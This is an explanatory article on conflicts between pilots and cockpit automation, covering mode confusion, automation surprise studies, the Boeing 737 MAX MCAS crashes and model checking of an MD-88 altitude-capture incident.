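# Conflicts between operators and autonomous systems whose actions they do not understand, and how models help explain them

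## What a conflict between an operator and an autonomous system is

A conflict between an operator and an autonomous system occurs when a person and a machine that share control of something, such as an aircraft or a robot, push it towards different states. The operator is the person who supervises the machine or shares control with it. The autonomous system is the part that can decide and act without waiting for the operator, such as an autopilot, a drone's onboard planning software or, more recently, a language-model agent, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. A conflict can arise even when the equipment works as designed and the operator wants the same result the machine is steering towards, because the operator may not know what the machine is doing or why.

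Research on these conflicts began in airliner cockpits. By the early 1990s, flight computers could follow a programmed route from takeoff through landing, and the pilots supervising them were reporting behaviour they could not explain. Psychologists studied these reports first, and computer scientists later built formal models of the encounters. The field's basic vocabulary comes from both groups.

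### Two agents and one aircraft

*What the heck is it doing?*, a 2012 paper by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, describes the operator and the automation as two agents acting on one physical system. Events that neither agent controls, such as failures, also affect the system. An agent here is anything that can decide and act on the system, whether or not it has a mind. An autopilot qualifies because it makes some mode changes without the pilot's prior consent, and sometimes despite what the pilot does.

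Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a clear case in the Boeing 737-300. During takeoff, at speeds below 64 knots, the autothrottle (the device that sets engine thrust) drives the thrust levers forward to the takeoff setting. If a pilot decides at 40 knots to abandon the takeoff and pulls the levers back, they will advance again unless the pilot also disengages the autothrottle.

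Pizziol and colleagues call two agents' actions incoherent when one tends to take the system to a state Sa and the other tends to take it to a different state Sb. Incoherent actions are a conflict when they, or their consequences, matter for something such as the mission or safety. Because this test applies to the system as a whole, each agent's actions can fit its own plan and still conflict with the other's. A conflict can also exist without the operator noticing anything.

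*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) instead defines conflict by goals. One agent is in conflict with another if one of the other's goals prevents the first from achieving one of its own. This definition suits a dispute over who controls a robot, but it fits badly when both agents have the same goal and differ only in what they believe about the situation. Many of the puzzling cases are of this kind, and the definition by actions covers them.

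Pizziol and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conflict by what makes the actions incoherent:

- In a logical conflict the goals contradict each other. An aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and of the two agents in charge of its vertical path one is to climb to 6,000 feet and the other to descend to 2,000. The way out is a trade-off between the goals, and researchers have proposed techniques from game theory for finding one.
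- In a physical conflict the goals are independent, but the agents need the same limited resource to reach them. One agent requires a certain rate of climb and another a certain rate of turn, and the engines may not supply enough thrust for both. The agents have to share the resource better.
- In a knowledge conflict the goals agree and the information differs. Both agents are to bring the aircraft to 5,000 feet. One estimates the present altitude at 6,000 feet and therefore descends, while the other estimates it at 4,000 and therefore climbs.

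The knowledge conflict and the logical conflict look the same at the controls, since in both one agent pushes the nose down while the other pulls it up. They need different remedies, however. A correct altitude reading ends the conflict if both agents are aiming for 5,000 feet, but not if one is aiming for 6,000 and the other for 2,000.

"Information" here includes beliefs, procedures and opinions as well as instrument readings. Pizziol and colleagues class two real incidents as knowledge conflicts. In one, an MD-88 airliner climbed past its assigned altitude after the pilot's mode changes had cancelled the levelling-off. In the other, a drone flew on to its next waypoint after a break for rain. Pizziol and colleagues write that neither agent in the airliner incident had properly assessed the consequences of its actions or explained them to the other.

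### Modes, mental models and surprises

A mode is a setting of the machine that determines how it responds to events and commands. In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) use a tighter definition from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, who define a mode as a mutually exclusive set of system behaviours. An autopilot might have one mode that holds an altitude and another that holds a rate of climb. Some modes can also be armed, which means they become active when the aircraft meets a condition, such as nearing a selected altitude. A pilot can therefore set up a mode change well before it happens.

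Modes cause trouble because the same input can mean different things in different modes. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The pilots probably confused two descent modes. The display read "3.3". The crew intended an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but in the active mode the figure meant 3,300 feet per minute. It was night, the weather was poor, and the crew could not see the ground.

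Psychologists first described mode errors in users of word processors and similar devices, which change mode only when the user does something. Sarter and Woods argued that this description no longer fitted the cockpit. A flight management system can change mode because the aircraft has reached a programmed target, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. A pilot can therefore make an error by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods argued that pilots needed mode awareness, their term for the ability to track and anticipate the automation's behaviour.

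Their evidence came from a series of studies at Ohio State University. They collected airline pilots' accounts of surprises and watched pilots retrain for computerised cockpits. They then had twenty airline pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator, with tasks and failures chosen to test what each pilot knew about the automation and could predict about its behaviour. Most of the difficulties they saw came from poor mode awareness or gaps in the pilots' mental models.

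A mental model is what a person believes about how a system works and what it will do next. Bredereke and Lankenau treat it as a second state machine that runs in the user's mind alongside the real one. A state machine describes a system as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. Ideally, each event moves both machines to matching states. Joshi and colleagues describe two ways a crew's mental model can fail to match the automation. The crew may believe a different mode is active, or may not fully understand how the active mode behaves.

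An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Earl Wiener, who studied automated cockpits in the 1980s, observed that pilots kept asking what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question: "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

That last question is about the past because the surprise tends to come late. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces the surprise to a miscommunication or a wrong assessment, which opens a gap between what the crew understand and what the automation is set up to do. Crews generally notice the gap when the aircraft flies through its target altitude or passes the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from their displays.

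Bredereke and Lankenau reproduce this delay in miniature. Their example is a machine with four modes that accepts two inputs, a and b, and a user whose mental model has only three modes. If the user enters a four times, the machine's outputs match the user's expectations throughout. If the second input is b instead, the result is different:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a | b | a | a |
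| Output the user expects | x | y | z | x |
| Output of the machine | x | y | z | z |

Input b moves the machine into the mode that the user does not know about. From step 2, the user is wrong about the machine, but its outputs still match the user's expectations until step 4. A user who assumes that the last button pressed caused the mismatch will therefore be wrong.

### Surprise, misunderstanding and conflict

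Surprise, misunderstanding and conflict often occur together and are easy to confuse. Surprise is a reaction to a particular event. Misunderstanding is an error or gap in the operator's mental model of the machine, which may have no consequences for years. Conflict is a relation between what the operator does and what the machine does.

An operator can be surprised by an autonomous system without misunderstanding its rules or being in conflict with it. For example, a warehouse supervisor who knows that a robot steers around obstacles might still be startled when it swerves, then see a box on the floor and leave the controls alone.

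A real case of misunderstanding without the other two is the aborted takeoff that Sarter and Woods presented to their twenty pilots. Only four responded completely correctly, and one of them explained that they had done so by following standard procedure, not by understanding what the automation was doing. The procedure kept the pilot and the autothrottle from opposing each other, but it did not fill the gap in the pilot's knowledge.

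A conflict can also continue after the operator understands it. Tessier and Dehais had eleven people remotely operate a ground robot to search for targets. While the operator was steering by hand, the experimenters triggered a battery failure, which made the robot start returning to base on its own. The interface then replaced the operator's camera view for four seconds with a message reporting the failure and the return. Nine operators handed control back at once. The other two kept control. They said they had understood the conflict but thought they had time to continue before the battery ran flat.

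The more common combinations of conflict and surprise are more dangerous. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, put ten light-aircraft pilots in a flight simulator with an autopilot that departed from the selected flight path near maximum speed. In one situation, air traffic control told the pilot to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above, but the autopilot began to climb to hold the speed down. Nine pilots faced this situation; the tenth had slowed down in time to avoid it. Eight of the nine climbed too far, risking a collision, with almost no surprise. All eight said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the overshoot, although the experimenters recorded one of them as detecting the conflict during the flight.

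Later in the same flight, the autopilot levelled off when the pilots had told it to descend. This time nearly all of them noticed, but only one claimed to understand why it happened, and the others reported that the autopilot had failed. Researchers who only counted surprises would therefore miss the first conflict, and if they only asked pilots whether they had noticed anything odd, they would not learn how badly the pilots understood the second.

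### What "model" means, and what an explanation should change

Researchers in this field use "model" for three things. One is a model of the machine, typically a state machine that lists an autopilot's modes and the events that switch it between them. Engineers can write this model with some confidence because a conventional autopilot's behaviour is known and deterministic.

Another model describes the operator's beliefs about the machine. It is a researcher's written reconstruction of a mental model, and it is much less reliable. Bredereke and Lankenau concede that mental models are unstable because people learn and forget, and at any moment use only the knowledge they assume is relevant. They defend even imperfect reconstructions, arguing that a confusion found in one has some chance of recurring in other people.

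The remaining sense is a model of the interaction, which describes what both agents can do and how each one's actions affect the other's options. Pizziol and colleagues build theirs as Petri nets, diagrams of places, tokens and transitions that show which events are possible at each moment. In their 2014 version, one token marks the autopilot's state and another marks the state the pilot can be aware of. The second token moves only when the pilot acts or perceives a signal. Pizziol and colleagues therefore don't have to guess how the pilot's mental model might be faulty, but they do have to assume that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic and reads every perceived signal correctly. Such a model can reveal a mode change that the pilot missed, but not a false belief about what the mode does.

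In a knowledge conflict, an explanation should change what the operator believes about which mode the machine is in, what caused it and what will follow. Those new beliefs should then change what the operator does next. An operator who understands the machine may let it continue, correct it or take over, and the two who kept control of the robot had received their explanation. An explanation alone cannot settle a logical conflict, where the goals still clash once everyone is well informed, or a physical one, where there is still too little thrust.

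The explanation an operator needs depends on which of their beliefs is wrong. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, separates inadequate mental models from inadequate information about the automation's state, and argues that no single remedy works for both. For the unexplained levelling-off, Pizziol and colleagues suggest the message "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent", which software could compose from the events that led to the mode change. Their pilots had already recited the autopilot's logic at least twice and practised the critical situations in the simulator, so a reminder of the general rules would have added little. The message would show them how a rule they had learned applied to the current flight. Sarter and Woods found the same problem in pilots who described the takeoff modes correctly in the debriefing but had been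 unable to use that knowledge when they needed it, and called such knowledge inert.

Woods and Sarter warn that a crew may not have enough time to recover if they discover only from the aircraft's movement that the automation is not doing what they expected. Even a correct explanation can therefore come too late if the system waits for the operator to ask for it.

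## Tracing why the operator did not understand

An investigator can usually tell a faulty mental model from a lack of information only after reconstructing the event from the machine's side. The reconstruction comes down to five questions, taken in order:

1. What did the machine do?
2. What triggered it?
3. What did the displays, alarms and controls show?
4. What did the operator believe?
5. Where did the failure lie: in the action, the trigger, the display or the belief?

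The evidence gets weaker further down the list. Flight recorders log sensor readings and control movements to the second, but investigators have to infer the crew's beliefs from what they said and did. Investigators also know how the event ended, so if they start with the operator, they can easily mistake a reasonable reading of the displays for carelessness.

In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues give a simple example based on the pilot's guide to the MD-11 airliner, though they made up many of the details. An aircraft is descending along a programmed path when the flight management system stops the descent and levels off. It does this because the aircraft is above its speed limit when it is 750 feet above the altitude to which that limit applies. A message on one display reports the excess speed, but the panel that shows the active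 modes doesn't change. A pilot who reads both correctly will believe that the aircraft is still in its ordinary descent mode and is merely too fast. The fault is therefore in the display, and Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding alerts for when the descent stops and starts again.

If the story were slightly different, the cause of the misunderstanding would be different too. If the mode panel had changed and the pilot had overlooked it, the problem would be the pilot's attention or a display that is easy to miss. Pizziol and colleagues call a change of state hidden if the machine doesn't indicate it, and unseen if the machine indicates it but the operator doesn't notice. If the pilot had seen the new mode and taken the levelling-off for a breakdown, the fault would lie in the pilot's mental model, though the pilot might not be to blame for that. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the pilot's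 guide for their example system with its specification and found that the two gave different conditions for moving from cruise to early descent, so a pilot who had learned the guide perfectly would still have been wrong about when the system makes that change.

The causes can also lie outside the cockpit. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) look for them with a risk-analysis method that covers organisations and safety culture as well as people and software.

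### Three design faults

Some designs invite misunderstanding more than others. From published accident analyses, Pizziol and colleagues collect three recurring faults in how autopilots and crews interact.

One cause of misunderstanding is a change that the machine makes by itself, such as an autopilot disconnecting without any action by the pilot, or the levelling-off during the descent. Pilots know what they have just done with the controls, but they learn of an automatic change only if a signal reaches them.

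Another is a command, such as a button press, that the machine ignores or carries out and then reverses. This is hard to notice because pilots have good reason to think that a command they have just given took effect.

The remaining fault is a side effect, where a single command triggers a chain of further changes. For instance, a pilot might adjust the aircraft's lateral guidance and correctly believe that the command worked, but wrongly assume that the vertical guidance has not changed.

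These features do not always lead to conflict, and some exist for good reason, such as leveling off to protect an aircraft that is flying too fast. They become dangerous when feedback is poor, which can happen even where the designers provided a warning. In the autopilot that Pizziol and colleagues built for their simulator experiment, exceeding the maximum speed disconnected the autopilot and set off an overspeed alarm. The system could not play two alarms at once, so the overspeed alarm silenced the disconnection alarm, leaving only visual signs that the autopilot had disconnected.

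All three faults appear in an older list of six that Rodriguez and colleagues take from work by Leveson. The other three are ambiguous interfaces, lack of appropriate feedback and inconsistent behaviour. Their descent system also illustrates inconsistency, because a pilot who infers from one of its messages how to respond to another will be wrong. It displays "ADD DRAG" when the aircraft is too fast, and the pilot must apply the speed brakes. If the aircraft is too slow, the system displays "REDUCE DRAG", but the pilot need do nothing because it will add thrust if the speed keeps falling.

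### Overtrust or poor information

Design faults make a machine hard to understand, but they don't explain why a competent pilot fails to understand it on a particular day. Psychologists disagree about the reason, and *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) contrasts two of their explanations.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced the problem to complacency. Operators whose automation has worked well come to trust it too much. They check it less and lose track of the situation, and this carelessness grows as long as nothing contradicts their trust. A single contradiction may then reduce that trust considerably. This explanation requires some optimal way of dividing attention, against which an observer can judge the operator. If complacency is the cause, the remedy is to make operators more resistant to it.

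In 2016, Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed a sensemaking account in which crews interpret each new signal through a frame, their current understanding of the situation. Crews may pass over signals that don't fit until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. They are then surprised and must adjust or replace the frame. On this account, the main difficulty is ambiguous information and incomplete knowledge of the system, so pilots should train on scenarios with conflicting signals. The account belongs to a tradition that studies people, machines and tools such as checklists as one cognitive system, which Sarter and Woods helped to found.

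Both accounts are consistent with a pilot looking straight at a display and failing to take it in, so such cases do not show which is right. De Boer and Dekker found three points on which the accounts differ: whether a surprise reduces trust, who discovers the problem, and what caused it.

De Boer and Dekker tested these with a questionnaire completed by 200 Dutch airline pilots. It asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 pilots described an event. De Boer and Dekker estimated that pilots were surprised about three times a year. In 90% of the events, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event damaged the aircraft.

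After the event, 59% of the pilots reported no change in their trust in the automation, and only 9% marked a loss in the upper half of a six-point scale. De Boer and Dekker count this against the complacency account. But Parasuraman and Manzey claimed only that one contradiction may reduce trust considerably, and about four pilots in ten did lose some. Some surprises also give pilots no reason to trust the automation less. One pilot described an aircraft turning back towards an earlier point on its route after someone had programmed a new approach. The pilot knew why it happened and was surprised for a fraction of a second.

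The pilots had noticed 89% of the surprises themselves, while an alerting system caught 7% and the other pilot 5%. De Boer and Dekker see this as evidence against complacency, because complacent pilots would have needed an alarm or a colleague to correct them. This is the weakest of their three inferences, because pilots can report only surprises that somebody noticed. Complacency should produce events that nobody notices, and the survey leaves those out. For example, the eight pilots who climbed too far in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator and reported noticing nothing would have had no surprise to enter on the form. De Boer and Dekker consider whether pilots might remember their own catches better, or credit themselves to protect their self-esteem, but they call this explanation slightly far-fetched.

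The evidence on causes depends on one word. Pilots could tick several causes, and 63% ticked "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker point out that pilots might use the term in three ways:

- The equipment is broken.
- The equipment works as built, but the design doesn't do what the designer intended.
- The equipment does what the designer intended, and the pilot expected something else.

They argue that strict certification makes broken equipment and design errors rare in airliners, so they interpret most of these answers as misunderstandings by the pilot. This is plausible, but they are using the pilots' most common answer to support the sensemaking account without evidence about the individual events.

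The remaining answers support that account less than the published percentages suggest. De Boer and Dekker report overtrust as 12% of answers and lack of system knowledge as 19%. But the 12% is a share of all 315 causes the pilots ticked, whereas the 63% for malfunction is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, overtrust comes to 21%. If the 19% is also a share of events, as seems likely, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. A separate question about surprises in general narrowly favours the sensemaking account. On a six-point frequency scale, lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and overtrust 2.9.

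The survey is therefore good evidence that noticed surprises are common and mostly harmless, but it doesn't settle which account is right. Accident databases have the opposite bias, since they contain the events that went badly and few that crews resolved in seconds. Du and colleagues used such databases to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each factor depends on others, and looked for the main contributors to automation surprise. They describe a vicious circle in which unexpected behaviour sharply raises the pilots' workload, which may lead to further surprises. Both accounts largely leave out this circle, which matters for accidents in which the automation acts repeatedly.

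### Whether pilots can explain what they see

Researchers can test knowledge more directly by asking pilots to explain an event and scoring the answers. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, 2017) did this with 202 airline pilots, 178 of whom returned usable questionnaires. Each pilot read three of five scenarios in which a properly working system did something unexpected, and listed as many possible explanations as they could. An answer counted as acceptable if it named an accurate cause, even if it did not explain how that cause produced the behaviour.

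| Scenario | What the aircraft did | Pilots giving only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Localizer intercept | Overshot the radio beam that marks the approach to the runway | 83% |
| Altitude capture | Kept climbing after the pilot entered a new, lower altitude | 49% |
| Takeoff default | Flew straight on when told to turn just after takeoff | 48% |
| Runway change | Held its heading and did not join the approach to the new runway | 29% |
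| Programmed descent | Missed the restrictions set for points along the way | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are the numbers of pilots in two of the scenarios (19 of 89 and 86 of 178).

Most pilots could work out why the aircraft overshot the beam, because a pilot flying by hand would also overshoot after approaching too fast and at too sharp an angle. Experience of hand flying does not help explain the altitude capture and takeoff scenarios, in which the autopilot does not act on a command. After takeoff, the autopilot will not turn until the aircraft reaches a certain altitude, which in most aircraft the crew can neither see nor adjust.

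The two hardest scenarios depend on calculations inside the flight management computer. Changing the runway can leave a gap in the programmed route, and the computer may then hold the last good heading. The problem doesn't arise if the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share. To the pilot, the same command therefore seems to work on some days and fail on others.

Pilots' rank, flight hours and source of training did not predict the quality of their answers, even though the captains in the sample averaged nearly 11,000 hours and the first officers about 2,400. A likely reason is that pilots have little chance to correct a wrong explanation while flying, because they cannot see the relevant data and the event usually passes without harm.

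Pilots who thought the flight management system was predictable gave better explanations, but the study cannot show whether that belief helped them or came from knowing more.

These results are stronger evidence than the survey for the sensemaking account's emphasis on gaps in knowledge, because they don't rely on pilots to identify their own mistakes. But the questions didn't test for complacency. The pilots also answered at a desk, without displays, and some of the scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. Their answers therefore don't prove whether they would be confused in flight or would remember the relevant rule in time.

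Mauro and colleagues recommend that pilots learn four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. The same list can help an investigator specify what an operator believed. Finding that a pilot did not know which sensor a function was using suggests a remedy, whereas finding only that the pilot misunderstood the automation is too vague to act on.

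### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. Most of the evidence for answering the five questions comes from two official reports: *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), and *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

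The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). On the Lion Air flight, MCAS automatically pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes.

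MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and either of two sensors measured an angle of attack above a threshold. The left sensor was wrong on both flights, reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian one. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

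This case has all three design faults. MCAS acted by itself, it undid the crew's corrections, and retracting the flaps, a routine step after takeoff, had the side effect of enabling it. The Lion Air crew extended the flaps again after the first nose-down movement and retracted them about two minutes later, and the long series of MCAS activations followed. According to KNKT, the voice recorder captured no discussion of the flaps while they were retracting.

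The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is close to a stall. Airspeed and altitude differed between the captain's and first officer's displays, and alerts flagged both disagreements. The crew could also feel the control column grow heavy and see the trim wheel turn as the stabilizer moved, but no light identified MCAS as the cause. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has sections on Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light and on "a plan to downplay MCAS".

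*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports from the Indonesian findings that the Lion Air crew did not know MCAS existed. Their actions suggest they thought they had an instrument problem and some unidentified trouble with the flight controls. The captain called for the airspeed checklist, which the first officer had difficulty finding. He began reading it ten seconds before the long series of MCAS activations started and was still working through it two and a half minutes later. MCAS activated ten times in that interval, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up.

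The captain then asked the first officer to take over, and from that point the corrections were too short. In the last minute before the final activation, the automatic system trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. When the first officer said that the aircraft was flying down, the captain replied that it was OK.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same sensor fault the evening before, and landed safely. After the stabilizer moved automatically three times, the captain judged that it was running away and switched off its electric motor, as the procedure for a runaway stabilizer requires. When the captain switched the motor back on a few minutes later, the movements returned almost at once, so the captain switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

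Their explanation of the event was still incomplete, though it had been enough to save the flight. The captain reported that the speed trim system, of which MCAS was an extension, had been running in the wrong direction, and suspected that the difference in airspeed readings was the cause. The captain did not tell the engineer about the stick shaker or switching off the motor, which were the details the engineers and the next crew most needed to know.

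The Ethiopian crash shows that better information was not always enough either. After the Lion Air accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a revision of the flight manual to include a description of the repeated nose-down movements and instructions to switch off the stabilizer motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the motor was on again. Another automatic movement followed five seconds later, and the nose dropped.

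The immediate fault was a bad sensor reading, in a design that let one sensor trigger MCAS. In terms of a knowledge conflict, the machine had the false information. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly and relied on the pilots to deal with it. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls, and would follow memorised procedures. The Los Angeles Times adds that Boeing expected a correct response within three seconds and never tested repeated activations in the simulator.

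Boeing's simulator tests could not have exposed the problem because engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the sensor failure behind the movement. The test pilots felt the nose drop and the controls grow heavy, without a stick shaker or conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. They had a single problem with an obvious remedy, while the accident crews had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' response, and cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow attention and delay action.

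Complacency explains little of this. The crews were flying by hand and opposed the movements from the start, so they were hardly neglecting to watch the automation. The sensemaking account fits the Lion Air flight better, because the earliest signals suggested an airspeed problem and the crew kept working on that problem while MCAS activated repeatedly. But this flight doesn't show that the sensemaking account explains surprises better in general, because a crew that doesn't know about a function can hardly trust it too much.

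The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots against every alert that a failure could produce. It also recommended standards for diagnostic tools that would show pilots the most urgent action when several alerts appear together. Such a tool can be useful without identifying the cause, because the crew who landed safely took the right action while still unsure why the stabilizer was moving.

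## Comparing the machine with what its operator expects

Designers can look for misunderstandings before anyone flies the aircraft by comparing how the machine behaves with how a pilot would reasonably expect it to behave. Rushby (2002) describes a method for doing this in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. The analyst writes the machine as one state machine and a plausible mental model as another, then uses model checking to run both on the same events and find the first disagreement. Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for one that breaks a stated rule and, if it finds one, prints the events that led there.

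Manufacturers more often put test pilots in a simulator. A test pilot resembles an airline pilot far more closely than a state machine does, but can fly only a few of the possible sequences of events. Model checking covers every sequence the model allows, but represents the pilot much more crudely. Rushby supports this approach by citing experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, where complete searches of simplified models generally found more faults than partial tests of the real systems. The search covers only the events that the analyst includes, so a model of MCAS that omitted sensor failures would have had the same gap as Boeing's simulator tests.

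### The kill-the-capture incident

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One of the MD-88 crews had the incident that became known as "kill-the-capture", which Pizziol and colleagues use as an example of a knowledge conflict.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. Vertical speed mode holds a chosen rate of climb, airspeed mode climbs at whatever rate keeps a chosen airspeed, and altitude hold keeps the aircraft level. The pilot can also arm the altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop at a selected altitude. If the capture is not armed, an aircraft in either climbing mode will climb past that altitude.

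A fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, flies the smooth curve into level flight. If the capture is armed when the aircraft gets close to the selected altitude, the autopilot enters ALT CAP by itself and disarms the capture. As long as the pilot leaves the controls alone, the aircraft levels off and enters altitude hold.

The crew had levelled at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered ALT CAP and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which switched the autopilot from ALT CAP to vertical speed mode. Because the capture was no longer armed,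 the autopilot would not level off at 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed and the autopilot later disarmed it. Closer attention would not have prevented the turn of the wheel, because nobody can read a display and stop their hand in a tenth of a second. It might have helped afterwards, since the aircraft still had several hundred feet to climb. But according to Rushby, the only sign that a change of pitch mode would cancel the levelling-off was that the word ALT had disappeared from one window of the mode display.

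### Two state machines

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) draws the two state machines as diagrams. The mental model has three states: altitude hold, capture active and capture not active. The capture button switches between the last two, and changing from one climbing mode to the other affects neither. The autopilot has four states because a capture can be active in two ways, either armed or in ALT CAP.

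If an analyst merges those two states into one, the diagrams differ by a single arrow. In the autopilot, selecting a climbing mode can lead from "capture active" to "capture not active", a transition that is missing from the pilot's diagram.

The pilot's model can leave out ALT CAP and still be a good one. A pilot might know about that mode and regard it as the way the aircraft carries out a capture. Good mental models leave out details that make no difference to the operator, and the search tests whether ALT CAP ever does.

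For the search, Rushby used Murphi, a program from Stanford University, and described the situation with three variables:

- **Pitch mode** is vertical speed, airspeed, ALT CAP or altitude hold.
- **Capture armed** is true or false, and belongs to the autopilot.
- **Ideal capture** is true or false, and records whether the capture is on in the pilot's mental model.

Six events can change these variables. The pilot can select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or press the capture button, which turns the capture on or off. The aircraft can also come near the selected altitude or arrive at it. In the mental model, coming near has no effect, and arriving turns the capture off.

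The two machines agree as long as this rule holds:

*ideal capture = (capture armed or pitch mode is ALT CAP)*

In other words, the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude exactly when the autopilot is set to stop there. Three events break the rule:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Ideal capture | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
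| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | **No** |

Murphi found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer. The same sequence occurred in the simulator, except that the captain also briefly used airspeed mode. In *Murphi busts an altitude*, Palmer (1999) built another model of the pilot and the autopilot, and that model failed on the sequence of events recorded in the incident.

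Rushby's model contains no altitudes or climb rates, and it allows impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before coming near it. A clean result still holds, because removing the impossible sequences cannot add one that breaks the rule. The impossible sequences occasionally cause false alarms, which the analyst can remove by adding detail. A more serious limitation is that Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and offered it only to explain the method.

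### Two more errors on the way to a repair

Both analyses started from a known incident, so they showed only that the method could reproduce a surprise. Rushby's attempts to repair the design are better evidence that the method can find new ones.

Leveson and Palmer proposed the first repair in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors* (1997). In their version, ALT CAP determines only how the aircraft curves into level flight, and the capture stays armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. This fixes the original problem. If the pilot selects vertical speed while the aircraft is levelling off, the rate of climb changes, but the aircraft still stops climbing at 5,000 feet.

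Murphi then found an error that occurs after only two events, when the pilot arms the capture and then presses the altitude hold button. Entering altitude hold now disarms the capture, but in the pilot's mental model it is still armed. For example, a pilot cleared to 5,000 feet might pause at 3,000 to let other traffic pass and then select vertical speed to resume the climb. The pilot would expect the aircraft to level off at 5,000 feet, but it would keep climbing.

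Rushby saw several reasonable ways for altitude hold to behave and chose to make it suspend the capture until the pilot resumes the climb. This behavior already matched the pilot's mental model, so only the autopilot had to change.

The next search found a third error. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude and enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. This disarms the capture, but the autopilot stays in ALT CAP and continues to level off. A pilot who had just received clearance to a higher altitude would find the aircraft levelling off at the old one.

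Rushby found no obvious best answer to this, so for simplicity he made the capture button do nothing during ALT CAP. Murphi then finished in 0.23 seconds and found no error. It reached 7 states and fired 41 rules. Firing a rule means trying one event in one state.

Six of the seven states come from the three pitch modes other than ALT CAP, each with the capture armed or not. The seventh is ALT CAP with the capture armed. Six events in seven states would make 42 firings, but the capture button has no effect in ALT CAP, which leaves 41.

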